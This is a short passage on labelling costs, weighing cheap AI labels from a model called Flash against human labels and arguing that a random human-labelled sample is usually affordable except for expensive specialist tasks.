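At these prices, a few thousand human labels cost more than all the AI labels from Flash, but only 2–7% as much as labelling everything by hand. A developer who switches to AI labels can therefore usually afford a random human-labelled sample. The sample may be too expensive for specialist tasks, where an expert's judgment can cost many times more than $0.67.
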